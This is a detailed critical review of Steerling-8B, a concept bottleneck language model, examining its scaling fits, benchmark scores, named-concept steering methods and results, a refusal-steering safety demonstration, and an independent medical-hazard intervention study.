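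Indirect evidence suggests that the unknown concepts account for much of the concept contribution. When Madsen and colleagues limited the unknown embeddings to 256 directions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to about 0.80, although the known concepts had the same design in both versions. The unknown concepts also have to cover what the Atlas labels leave out, such as grammar, which affects almost every token. Neither point establishes how large their share is. The simplest way to find out would be to publish the known and unknown terms separately. Another would be to delete the known part and measure how much the loss rises, much as Guide Labs did with the residual.

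The formula also ignores signs. If the known concepts contribute +4, the unknown concepts −3 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, almost exactly the reported average. But the two concept terms largely cancel out, leaving +1, so the residual accounts for half of the final logit of 2.

A term can also be large without affecting the choice of word. For example, adding 3.4 to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To measure influence on the choice, the formula would have to compare a token's logit with those of other tokens.

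### Does the cost grow with scale?

To estimate how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without it and studied how the difference changes with size. They trained four families of models, left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without the module, with backbones of 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. The most direct test would have been to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module.

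For each family they fixed four compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. Within a budget, they trained four to six model sizes, giving smaller models more text so that the total stayed about the same. A curve through the results shows which size gives the lowest loss for that budget. Two power laws then describe how the best size and the lowest loss change with the budget *C*:

best size ∝ *C*^(size exponent)

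lowest loss ∝ *C*^(loss exponent)

A separate fit to all the models estimates the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

loss = irreducible loss + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

| Family | Size exponent | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
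| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the penalty does not grow. In a shorter summary, they write that the models with concepts have "the same slope and a small constant gap". Ismail and colleagues had already described the penalty as a "fixed tax" in 2025, based on three model sizes per family.

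The table shows different slopes with and without the module. For both kinds of model, the 90% intervals of the two loss exponents do not overlap. In the left-to-right family, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. The size exponents in that family also differ by more than the margin of error. Ten times the compute makes the best model 3.4 times as large without the module and 4.2 times as large with it. The effect of a fixed shift in an exponent multiplies with every increase in compute, so it is not a fixed overhead.

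The loss exponents favour the developer's main claim. Models with concepts improve faster, so their disadvantage shrinks over this range. But if both trends continued, models with concepts would eventually overtake those without, and nothing in the design explains why they should.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the concept library, which has the same size in every model. It adds about 74 million parameters to the smallest backbone, which has 9 million, so the concept module makes up 89% of that model, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, and the slope looks steep because this disadvantage shrinks as models grow. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the fits partly measure that shrinking disadvantage, so they are a poor guide to how much the module worsens a large model's performance.

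The estimates of irreducible loss raise the same doubt. Taken literally, they imply that adding concepts lowers the best loss a left-to-right model could reach from 1.86 to 1.19. That is hard to believe, since both families predict the same kind of text and the limit should depend mostly on the text. The intervals are wide enough to overlap, so the data probably can't determine the limit.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the report claims. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without concepts, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with them, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B itself used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the comparison, and has no counterpart without the concept module.

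The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The joint formula gave 2.61 nats and the actual loss was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12% higher than forecast. Extending the power law would have given 2.25, an error of 0.47 nats. This is useful evidence that developers can plan a model with concepts from small experiments. But the forecast used only models with concepts, so it can't show how much better an eight-billion-parameter model would do without them.

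### Benchmarks against other models

Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 graphics processors and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training brought the total to 1.35 trillion. Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that other developers released between 2023 and early 2025. The table shows three of the seven tests for base models: HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Compute is relative to Steerling-8B, and scores are percentages. The last column gives averages over six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

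| Model | Compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Base average | Instruct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | ~2× | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | ~2× | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | ~2× | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | ~4× | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | ~5× | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | not listed |
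| Llama 3 8B | ~16× | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

According to the report, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average. The six other base models average 57.8 and Steerling-8B scores 51.6, which is 6.2 points or 11% lower and roughly matches the claim. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. Steerling-8B trails each of the other four by 14% to 23%.

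Madsen and colleagues also write that Steerling-8B is ahead of models with comparable compute budgets. It beats two of the three models their table lists at about twice its compute, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but trails the third, LLaDA, by ten points. LLaDA is also the most similar model, since both are diffusion models with eight billion parameters. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes from GSM8K. On the other six tests, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

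The 10% figure doesn't apply to the version trained to follow instructions. That version averages 33.6, which is 26% below the 45.4 average of the five rivals with published scores, and it beats only Llama 2.

Part of this gap comes from a pretraining problem unrelated to concepts. The typical share of blanks rose from 20% to 80% over the run, which Madsen and colleagues believe left the model with too little context to learn from. MMLU accuracy peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. A short test supports their explanation. Training on ten billion more tokens with a random share of blanks raised MMLU accuracy from 29.8% to 41.6%, while training on the same number with around 80% blanks lowered it to 28.0%.

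The pretraining data also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training added more of both, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. This suggests that the model's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek on this test comes more from the choice of data than from the architecture.

The benchmarks can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance because the models also differ in compute, data and training, and the scores for the other models come mostly from their developers' own reports. The benchmarks do show that a model with a large concept module can reach roughly the level of good open models from 2023.

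### Do the concepts get better as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become easier to understand with scale. They base this on four measures. Two are the concept loss and independence loss from training, computed on new text. The third is the concept contribution, and the fourth is known concept alignment, the language model's rating, out of 5, of how well the words a concept promotes fit its name.

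For each measure, they fitted a curve that levels off as compute increases,

measure = limit ± *A* × *C*^(−β)

and a second one that treats the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately. They fitted both to small models and then extended them to Steerling-8B. The forecasts below are for the base model.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Base model | Instruct model |
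|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improve with compute in both kinds of model, which is evidence against the worry that larger models would learn to bypass their concepts. But the curves based on compute alone fit the small models only moderately well. For the diffusion models, they explain 50% to 75% of the variation, while the curves based on size and tokens explain 88% to 94%.

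The two curves lead to opposite conclusions about independence. Madsen and colleagues highlight that Steerling-8B reached 1.55, better than the 2.16 forecast by one curve. The other curve, which fits the small models better, forecast 0.62, so by that standard the known and unknown parts overlap about two and a half times as much as expected. Training the model to follow instructions then raised the loss to 2.86, above the 1.91 at the end of pretraining. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a conversation, where a question and its answer can differ more than neighbouring passages of an article do.

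The low concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. In the chunks used to test the annotator, it assigned about eight of the 33,732 possible labels to each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 / 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. If the validation text has a similar number of labels per chunk, a loss of 0.002 is hard to distinguish from the loss of a model that ignores the text.

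Guide Labs reports better evidence of detection, an AUC of 96.2%. This means a text with a given concept scores higher than one without it about 96% of the time, so the concept neurons clearly respond to the text. If the reference labels came from Atlas, as in the company's earlier tests, the result also reflects Atlas's mistakes.

Known concept alignment is in some ways the most interesting of the four, because no pretraining loss directly teaches a concept to promote words that match its name. On the judge's scale, 3 means the words partly represent the concept but include many unrelated ones, and 4 means they mostly represent it. An average of 3.77 is therefore good, but many concepts could still have poor matches. The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1, the same model that named the Atlas concepts. It rated only the words a concept promotes, but a reader also needs the passages that activate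 the concept's neuron to match its name.

More training didn't improve every measure during Steerling-8B's pretraining. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the large share of blanks combined with the shift from Atlas labels to the model's own activations.

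Results from the small models also suggest a trade-off. With the same compute, larger models do better on concept loss and independence (whether concepts stay separate from the unnamed channel), while smaller models trained on more text do better on alignment (whether each concept promotes the words its name suggests). How a developer should divide compute between model size and training text therefore depends on which of these properties matters more to them.

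## Steering generation by named concept in an eight-billion-parameter model

A user can steer Steerling-8B by picking one of its 33,732 named concepts, such as "tenant-landlord legal relations", and strengthening or weakening it while the model generates text. This requires no retraining and no change to the prompt. The user then reads the output to check the effect, since a concept that promotes fitting words in theory may still fail to change what the model writes.

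### Adding a concept

Madsen and colleagues steer with the concept's embedding *K*, in three steps:

1. Scale *K* to length 1, which gives a direction *e*.
2. Choose a strength γ.
3. At each generation step, add γ × *e* to the hidden state of every position that is still blank, in every layer from a chosen one onward.

Steering leaves finished words unchanged. In the Guide Labs website post *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explains that this matches the model's training and that steering weakens as the blanks fill up, which helps keep the text fluent.

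A fixed γ would affect some concepts much more than others, because some directions line up more closely with the final layer's weights *W*(*y*) for particular tokens *y*. The strength is therefore different for each concept:

γ = τ / (largest value of *e* · *W*(*y*) over all tokens *y*)

The target τ is the same for all concepts. As a made-up example, suppose τ is 10. A concept whose best-matching token has a dot product of 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one whose best-matching token has a dot product of 2 gets a strength of 5. In both cases, if a single addition were passed directly to the final layer, the largest increase in any token's logit would be 10.

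The actual increase can be quite different from the intended one. Each layer passes its input to the next layer along with its own changes, so the additions accumulate. If ten layers each add γ × *e* and otherwise leave that direction unchanged, the final layer receives ten times the intended amount. In practice, later layers may also strengthen, weaken or redirect the addition.

Activation steering, an established way to steer ordinary language models, adds a direction to the hidden state. Developers usually get the direction by comparing a finished model's activations on texts with and without some property. Madsen and colleagues argue that their direction is better because Steerling-8B itself uses *K* to form its predictions, so nobody has to estimate it. That is true at the bottleneck, after the backbone's last layer. But steering adds the direction at earlier layers, and no pretraining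 loss requires those layers to represent the concept along the same direction.

### Which edits have a predictable effect?

The exact decomposition of the logits predicts what happens when someone changes a concept's activation *k* at the bottleneck:

change in the logit of *y* = (new *k* − old *k*) × (*K* · *W*(*y*))

In the tennis example from the previous section, setting the activation to zero lowers the logit of "serve" by exactly 1.6.

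This prediction holds only if the rest of the hidden state, including the residual, stays fixed. Recalculating the residual after the edit would add back exactly what the edit removed, so no logit would change.

Steering in earlier layers changes the input to all the later layers, which changes the hidden state, every concept's activation and the residual. A user can measure the effect by running the model, but can't predict it from the decomposition. Even for an edit at the bottleneck, the formula covers only one prediction step, because a different word in one blank changes the context for all the other blanks.

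One practical reason to steer in earlier layers may be that edits there don't have the size limit that edits at the bottleneck do. A bottleneck activation can't exceed 1, so raising it adds at most (1 − *k*) × (*K* · *W*(*y*)) to a logit.

### Removing a concept

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues make γ negative, which pushes the hidden states away from the concept. They also lower the logits of the words it promotes. For the second part, they calculate how well each token matches the concept:

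*a*(*y*) = *e* · *W*(*y*)

The obvious next step is to subtract *s* × *a*(*y*) from each logit, where *s* is the strength of the suppression. The trouble is that many tokens have a negative match, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. In this invented example, *s* is 10:

| Token | Match with a publishing concept | Plain subtraction | Positive matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | 0.8 | −8 | −8 |
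| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "breakpoints" | −0.4 | +4 | 0 |

When Madsen and colleagues used plain subtraction to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing", it promoted the words "problem" and "breakpoints". The subtraction multiplies the odds of "breakpoints" against "the" by *e*⁴, or about 55, although software has nothing to do with suppressing publishing. They therefore apply a ReLU to the matches, so the subtraction only affects words that the concept promotes.

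The ReLU corrects only half of the procedure, because the negative push on the hidden states is unfiltered and can still favour words that point away from the concept. Like CB-LLM's word bonuses, the subtraction also does not depend on context, so it penalises "journal" as heavily in a sentence about a diary as in one about a scientific publisher.

Nguyen describes another method, which removes the concept's contribution at the bottleneck. In his example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and the unsteered model recommends a lawyer or mediation. The edit is meant to stop the model from bringing up landlord-tenant law while leaving it able to answer. The edit's effect is predictable from the decomposition, but the post gives an example and no success rate.

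### How well steering works

Guide Labs published two sets of scores, both from a language model acting as judge. In the August report, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which also named the Atlas concepts, reads each text twice. Given the concept's name and description, it first rates how strongly the text expresses the concept, from 0 (absent) through 1 (weak or indirect) to 2 (clearly present). It then rates the writing from 0 (incoherent) to 2 (fluent).

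The harmonic mean combines the two averages:

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

It is low if either score is low, so a fluent text on the wrong subject doesn't do well.

Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each in February. Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 random concepts on a model from the end of pretraining, using a fixed prompt and 128 tokens of output. They compared steering against prompting with the concept's name and description, then repeated the steering test after mid-training.

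| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 100 concepts | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February, 100 concepts | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| After pretraining, 72 concepts | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, 72 concepts | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, 72 concepts | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
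| After mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly has an effect. Unsteered text almost never expresses the chosen concept, while after mid-training the average score is between "weak" and "clearly present". These averages put a lower limit on the success rate. Since no text can score above 2, an average of 1.247 means at least 62% of the texts expressed the concept to some degree, and at least about 25% expressed it clearly.

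Steering lowered fluency by 16% in February and by 12% after pretraining, compared with no steering. Steered text was 39% less fluent than prompted text. Prompted text was more fluent than unsteered text, perhaps because the model writes better when it has a definite subject.

Prompting also had the best harmonic mean, though steering expressed the concepts more strongly. After mid-training, steering's harmonic mean rose to 1.148, close to prompting's 1.156. But the prompting score comes from the model before mid-training, which improved the model on every benchmark in the developer's comparison. Prompting may have improved too, but the report doesn't include a new score for it.

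The harmonic mean can be misleading here because it combines averages over many texts. Suppose half of the texts express the concept clearly but are gibberish, and the other half are fluent but off the subject. Both averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean, although every text has failed. Madsen and colleagues therefore also calculate the harmonic mean for each text before averaging. This score rose from 0.843 after pretraining to 0.963 after mid-training, but they don't report it for prompting.

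### Training the model to respond

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Their concept neurons stayed near zero throughout the text. Madsen and colleagues found that these concepts were less common and concluded that the model had never learned how to respond to an added direction, because nothing like it occurred in training.

They therefore added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training. These used about 400 million tokens, with labels that mark which tokens express a concept instead of labelling whole chunks. During these phases, they added the concept's embedding at the marked positions and trained the model on two extra losses:

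*L*(respond) = average of −log *k*

*L*(express) = average of −log *P*(any of the concept's typical words)

The first loss trains the concept neuron to activate when someone adds the concept. The second trains the model to write words that are unusually common in text about the concept. Training still includes the usual token loss to keep the text coherent.

The team compared two 10-billion-token runs that differed only in whether they included the steering phases. Adding the phases barely changed the concept score, which went from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, so they mainly made steered text more fluent. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. The concept score was 1.072 at the end of pretraining, and most of its rise since then must have come from ordinary training on better data, since the run without the steering phases also reached 1.208.

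The full run of 150 billion tokens ended with a quality score of 1.064, lower than the short run's. The steering phases came early in both runs, so the long stretch of normal training that followed in the full run may have partly undone their effect. The different data used in the two runs could also explain the gap. Later instruction tuning didn't include the steering losses, and the report gives no steering scores for the tuned model.

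Known concept alignment rates how well a concept's words fit its name. After the steering phases, a good rating partly reflects the second loss, which trains the model on lists of typical words.

### Combining concepts

Nguyen calls the ability to add, remove and combine concepts "concept algebra" and gives examples. Without steering, the model continues the phrase "Things to know before you start" with instructions for installing games on a Mac. With steering, it continues the same phrase on five other subjects. The post also presents steering with several concepts at once, but its 2,000 scored texts don't measure how well combinations work.

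The method adds the embeddings of the chosen concepts and scales the sum to length 1. If two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 (1/√2) with each. If one is longer, it has more influence. The strength depends on the single token that best matches the combined direction, which may belong to only one of the concepts. A user who asks for tenancy law and a sympathetic tone could therefore get text that is mostly about tenancy law, with little of the tone.

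Nguyen criticises activation patching, which replaces parts of a model's hidden states, because changing two things at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects. The same criticism applies to steering Steerling-8B in its earlier layers, since the effects of two concepts add up exactly only at the bottleneck. Researchers could test combinations by having the judge rate each requested concept separately and comparing the scores with those for steering one concept at a time.

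### Is it better than other ways of steering?

Steering Steerling-8B differs from activation steering in ordinary models in two ways. The model comes with tens of thousands of named directions, and nobody has to collect examples to find them. Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept module makes steering without prompts possible in a way that no other existing model allows, but this contradicts their own report, which describes activation steering in ordinary models as well established.

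It is unknown whether those directions also work better. The test with 72 concepts follows a protocol that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, but it compares the model only with prompting, not with directions extracted from activations or features from a sparse autoencoder. No published study seems to compare a large concept bottleneck model with both of these methods on the same concepts and with the same judge.

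Steerling-8B would be the best model for such a comparison, since its weights are public. Researchers could extract a direction for each concept from its hidden states, train a sparse autoencoder on the same states, and steer with both kinds of direction and with *K*, at strengths that give equally fluent text. If *K* expressed the concepts better, the advantage would have to come from the concept training. If it didn't, a developer could get the same control from an ordinary model, at least for concepts with enough examples.

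Nguyen also argues that prompting is unreliable, because users can override a system prompt and because a prompt doesn't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result. These would be good reasons to prefer steering in some products, even if the text is somewhat less fluent. But the tests use neutral prompts, so they don't measure whether steering works better than prompting when a user tries to override it.

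### Safety demonstrations

Guide Labs' March 2026 post *Alignment Without Retraining* proposes using concepts to diagnose and correct harmful answers. A developer first checks which concepts were active and which training documents resemble the answer. The developer can then suppress the concepts responsible, or record the pattern of concept activations behind a refusal and impose it on the model when it gets a harmful request.

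The share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29% on requests from a public dataset about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Guide Labs reports that this was better than fine-tuning a Llama 8B base model on 10,000 corrective examples. The post doesn't give the number of requests tested. The comparison also involves two different base models, so it can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the models.

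A second difficulty is that copying the pattern of a refusal would make the model refuse every request, so the method needs a reliable way to recognise harmful requests and a test of how often it refuses harmless ones. The post reports neither. Copying a whole pattern also makes little use of the concept names, since a developer could record and impose it without knowing what any of the neurons stand for.

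Guide Labs acknowledges that the approach depends on the quality of the concepts and that testing of its reliability has only begun. After the intervention, almost three in ten requests still produced a harmful answer. The starting model had no safety training, so the result doesn't show whether concept control would add anything to a model that already refuses most such requests.

### An independent test on medical messages

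In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether changing concepts could correct a model's mistakes. They used 400 descriptions of patients' situations, half written by a doctor and half real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Doctors had judged 144 of the descriptions to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of medicines, and 256 to be harmless.

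Each model generated an answer about whether a message needed action. A program then searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care" and counted the hazard as detected if it found such a phrase. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and the comparison model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (2024), detected 65 (45%).

For each case, the researchers used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between hazards Steerling-8B had detected and hazards it had missed. They set these concepts to fixed values between 0 and 1 at the bottleneck for every token. In another version, they used high but realistic values taken from the detected cases. As a control, they set randomly chosen concepts to 0 or 1.

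Basu and colleagues tested three methods on Qwen. One trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the activations of the 20 features most closely associated with hazards. The other two, which they call activation patching and a truthfulness separator vector, worked at different layers and added a direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. The table shows the main results. Steerling-8B was scored only on the 132 hazards the doctor wrote.

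| Model | Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to high, realistic values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling-8B | Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
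| Qwen 2.5 7B | Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B made the model slightly worse at detecting hazards and worked no better than changing random concepts. At every setting, the model lost at least as many detections as it gained. Basu and colleagues conclude that interpretable concepts don't reliably let people correct errors, and that the corrections that did occur came from a general disturbance of the model.

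The study's own figures suggest that the interventions on Steerling-8B may hardly have disturbed it. Of its concept activations, 99.92% are below 0.01, so setting 20 random concepts to zero barely changes the activations. Yet 55 of the 132 results changed. Chance is a more likely cause than the interventions, because the models' original answers were randomly sampled, and the study mentions switching to deterministic output only for the two direction-based methods on Qwen.

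A rough calculation supports this. Steerling-8B originally detected 36% of the doctor's hazards. If each new answer had an independent 36% chance of detecting its hazard, running the model again would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and lost 29. The study doesn't include a rerun with no concepts changed, which would have measured how much of the change was chance.

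Steerling-8B also performed the task poorly to begin with, so an intervention had little skill to improve. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless messages, and its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The prompt may partly explain this. It assigned the model the role of "a clinical triage assistant" and gave it instructions, but Basu and colleagues cite the release of the base model, which Nguyen had stressed in February was not trained to follow instructions. The base model had learned to continue text, so it may have continued the prompt instead of answering it. Qwen was trained to follow instructions, so the gap between the two models is weak evidence about concept bottlenecks.

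Basu and colleagues also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues put medicine at 8% of the library, or about 2,700 concepts. The discrepancy doesn't affect which concepts the study used, because they were chosen by their activations instead of their names. But describing them all as medical makes the failure look more surprising than it is, since the model doesn't have a huge set of medical concepts. If only 8% are medical, most of the random concepts were probably unrelated to medicine.

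Another problem was that the selection used the absolute difference in activation between detected and missed cases, so some of the chosen concepts may have been more active when the model missed a hazard. Setting all 20 to 1 would strengthen those too. The differences were also very small, with an average activation across the chosen concepts of 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

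According to the study, the failure occurs because so few concepts are active that they contribute almost nothing to the output. Sparse activation doesn't prove this, because the active 0.08% of the library's 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that Steerling-8B is designed to use at each position. Those concepts could still affect the output a great deal, although the developer's published average doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute on their own.

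The developer obtained its scores by adding a direction in earlier layers, a steering method the study did not test. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. The developer's scores measure whether the model can write about a requested subject, while the study measured whether changing concepts at the bottleneck improves the model's judgement. Correcting a judgement is harder because someone has to know which concepts the model should have used.

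### What the Qwen results add

The separator vector did best, correcting 24% of the missed hazards and losing 6% of the detected ones. However, the researchers calculated it from the same cases they tested it on, whereas they left out the case being tested when choosing concepts for Steerling-8B. They did not finish comparing the vector with a random direction at this strength. At half the strength, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests that the separator vector's direction carries useful information.

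These figures cover only the hazardous messages. A model that recommended urgent care to everyone would correct every miss, so a fair test would also count the harmless messages that the steered model flags.

The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which is not very sparse. The intervention also changed no answers, although replacing a layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's imperfect copy would usually change at least some. It may not have reached the model as intended.

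Basu and colleagues claim that Qwen's hidden states contain far more information about hazards than its answers express. A probe on the hidden states separated hazards from harmless messages with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Qwen's answers detected only 45% of the hazards. They call this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things. A less strict search for phrases in the answers also raised detection from 45% to 73%.

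The probe may have learned to detect simpler features of the texts than medical danger. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in texts written by a doctor, while most of the harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that detected only who wrote a text would score about 0.83. This probe reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so simple differences in wording probably account for much of its success.

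### Do the concepts drive the output?

A more general objection is that training on concept labels may only make a model look interpretable. A loss trains the concept neurons to activate at the right moments, but the unnamed concepts and the residual may still determine which words the model generates. This happened when CB-LLM's generator was trained without adversarial training. Its concept neurons detected DBpedia subjects almost perfectly but mostly failed to steer the text.

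Madsen and colleagues answer with five conditions that they require of an interpretable model:

- Nativeness means that the concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts how an edit will change a logit, within a stated margin of error.
- Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of edit.
- Interpretation means that each concept's description is accurate.
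- Coverage means that the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the residual reported separately.

They argue that the bottleneck guarantees nativeness and makes agreement exact, that the concept labels support interpretation, and that the other losses keep the residual from taking over. They acknowledge that meeting these conditions doesn't make the whole model understandable, and that a neuron can meet the first three while leaking information its name doesn't mention, such as a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

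This answers part of the objection. Unlike a probe, a concept neuron in Steerling-8B must be part of the computation that produces the output, because its activation enters the logit. But a concept that adds only 0.001 to a logit also counts as native, and the decomposition perfectly predicts the effect of removing it. Only coverage measures how much the concepts matter, but the definition sets no minimum coverage, and the published measure counts named and unnamed concepts together.

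Agreement is exact for edits at the bottleneck, but the steering scores come from edits in earlier layers. Those edits lacked validity until mid-training, as shown by the third of the concepts that did not respond to them. The steering phases were meant to fix this, but the report doesn't say how many concepts still fail to respond.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the model relies on named concepts when it writes without steering. The steering strength is set from the final layer's weights, so steering can make a concept's words more likely even if the model rarely uses that concept otherwise. A direct test would be to take ordinary passages in which a named concept is active, set that concept's activation to zero while holding the residual fixed, and measure how much less likely the original words become. Repeating the test on equally active unnamed concepts would show how much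 of the model's writing depends on the named ones.
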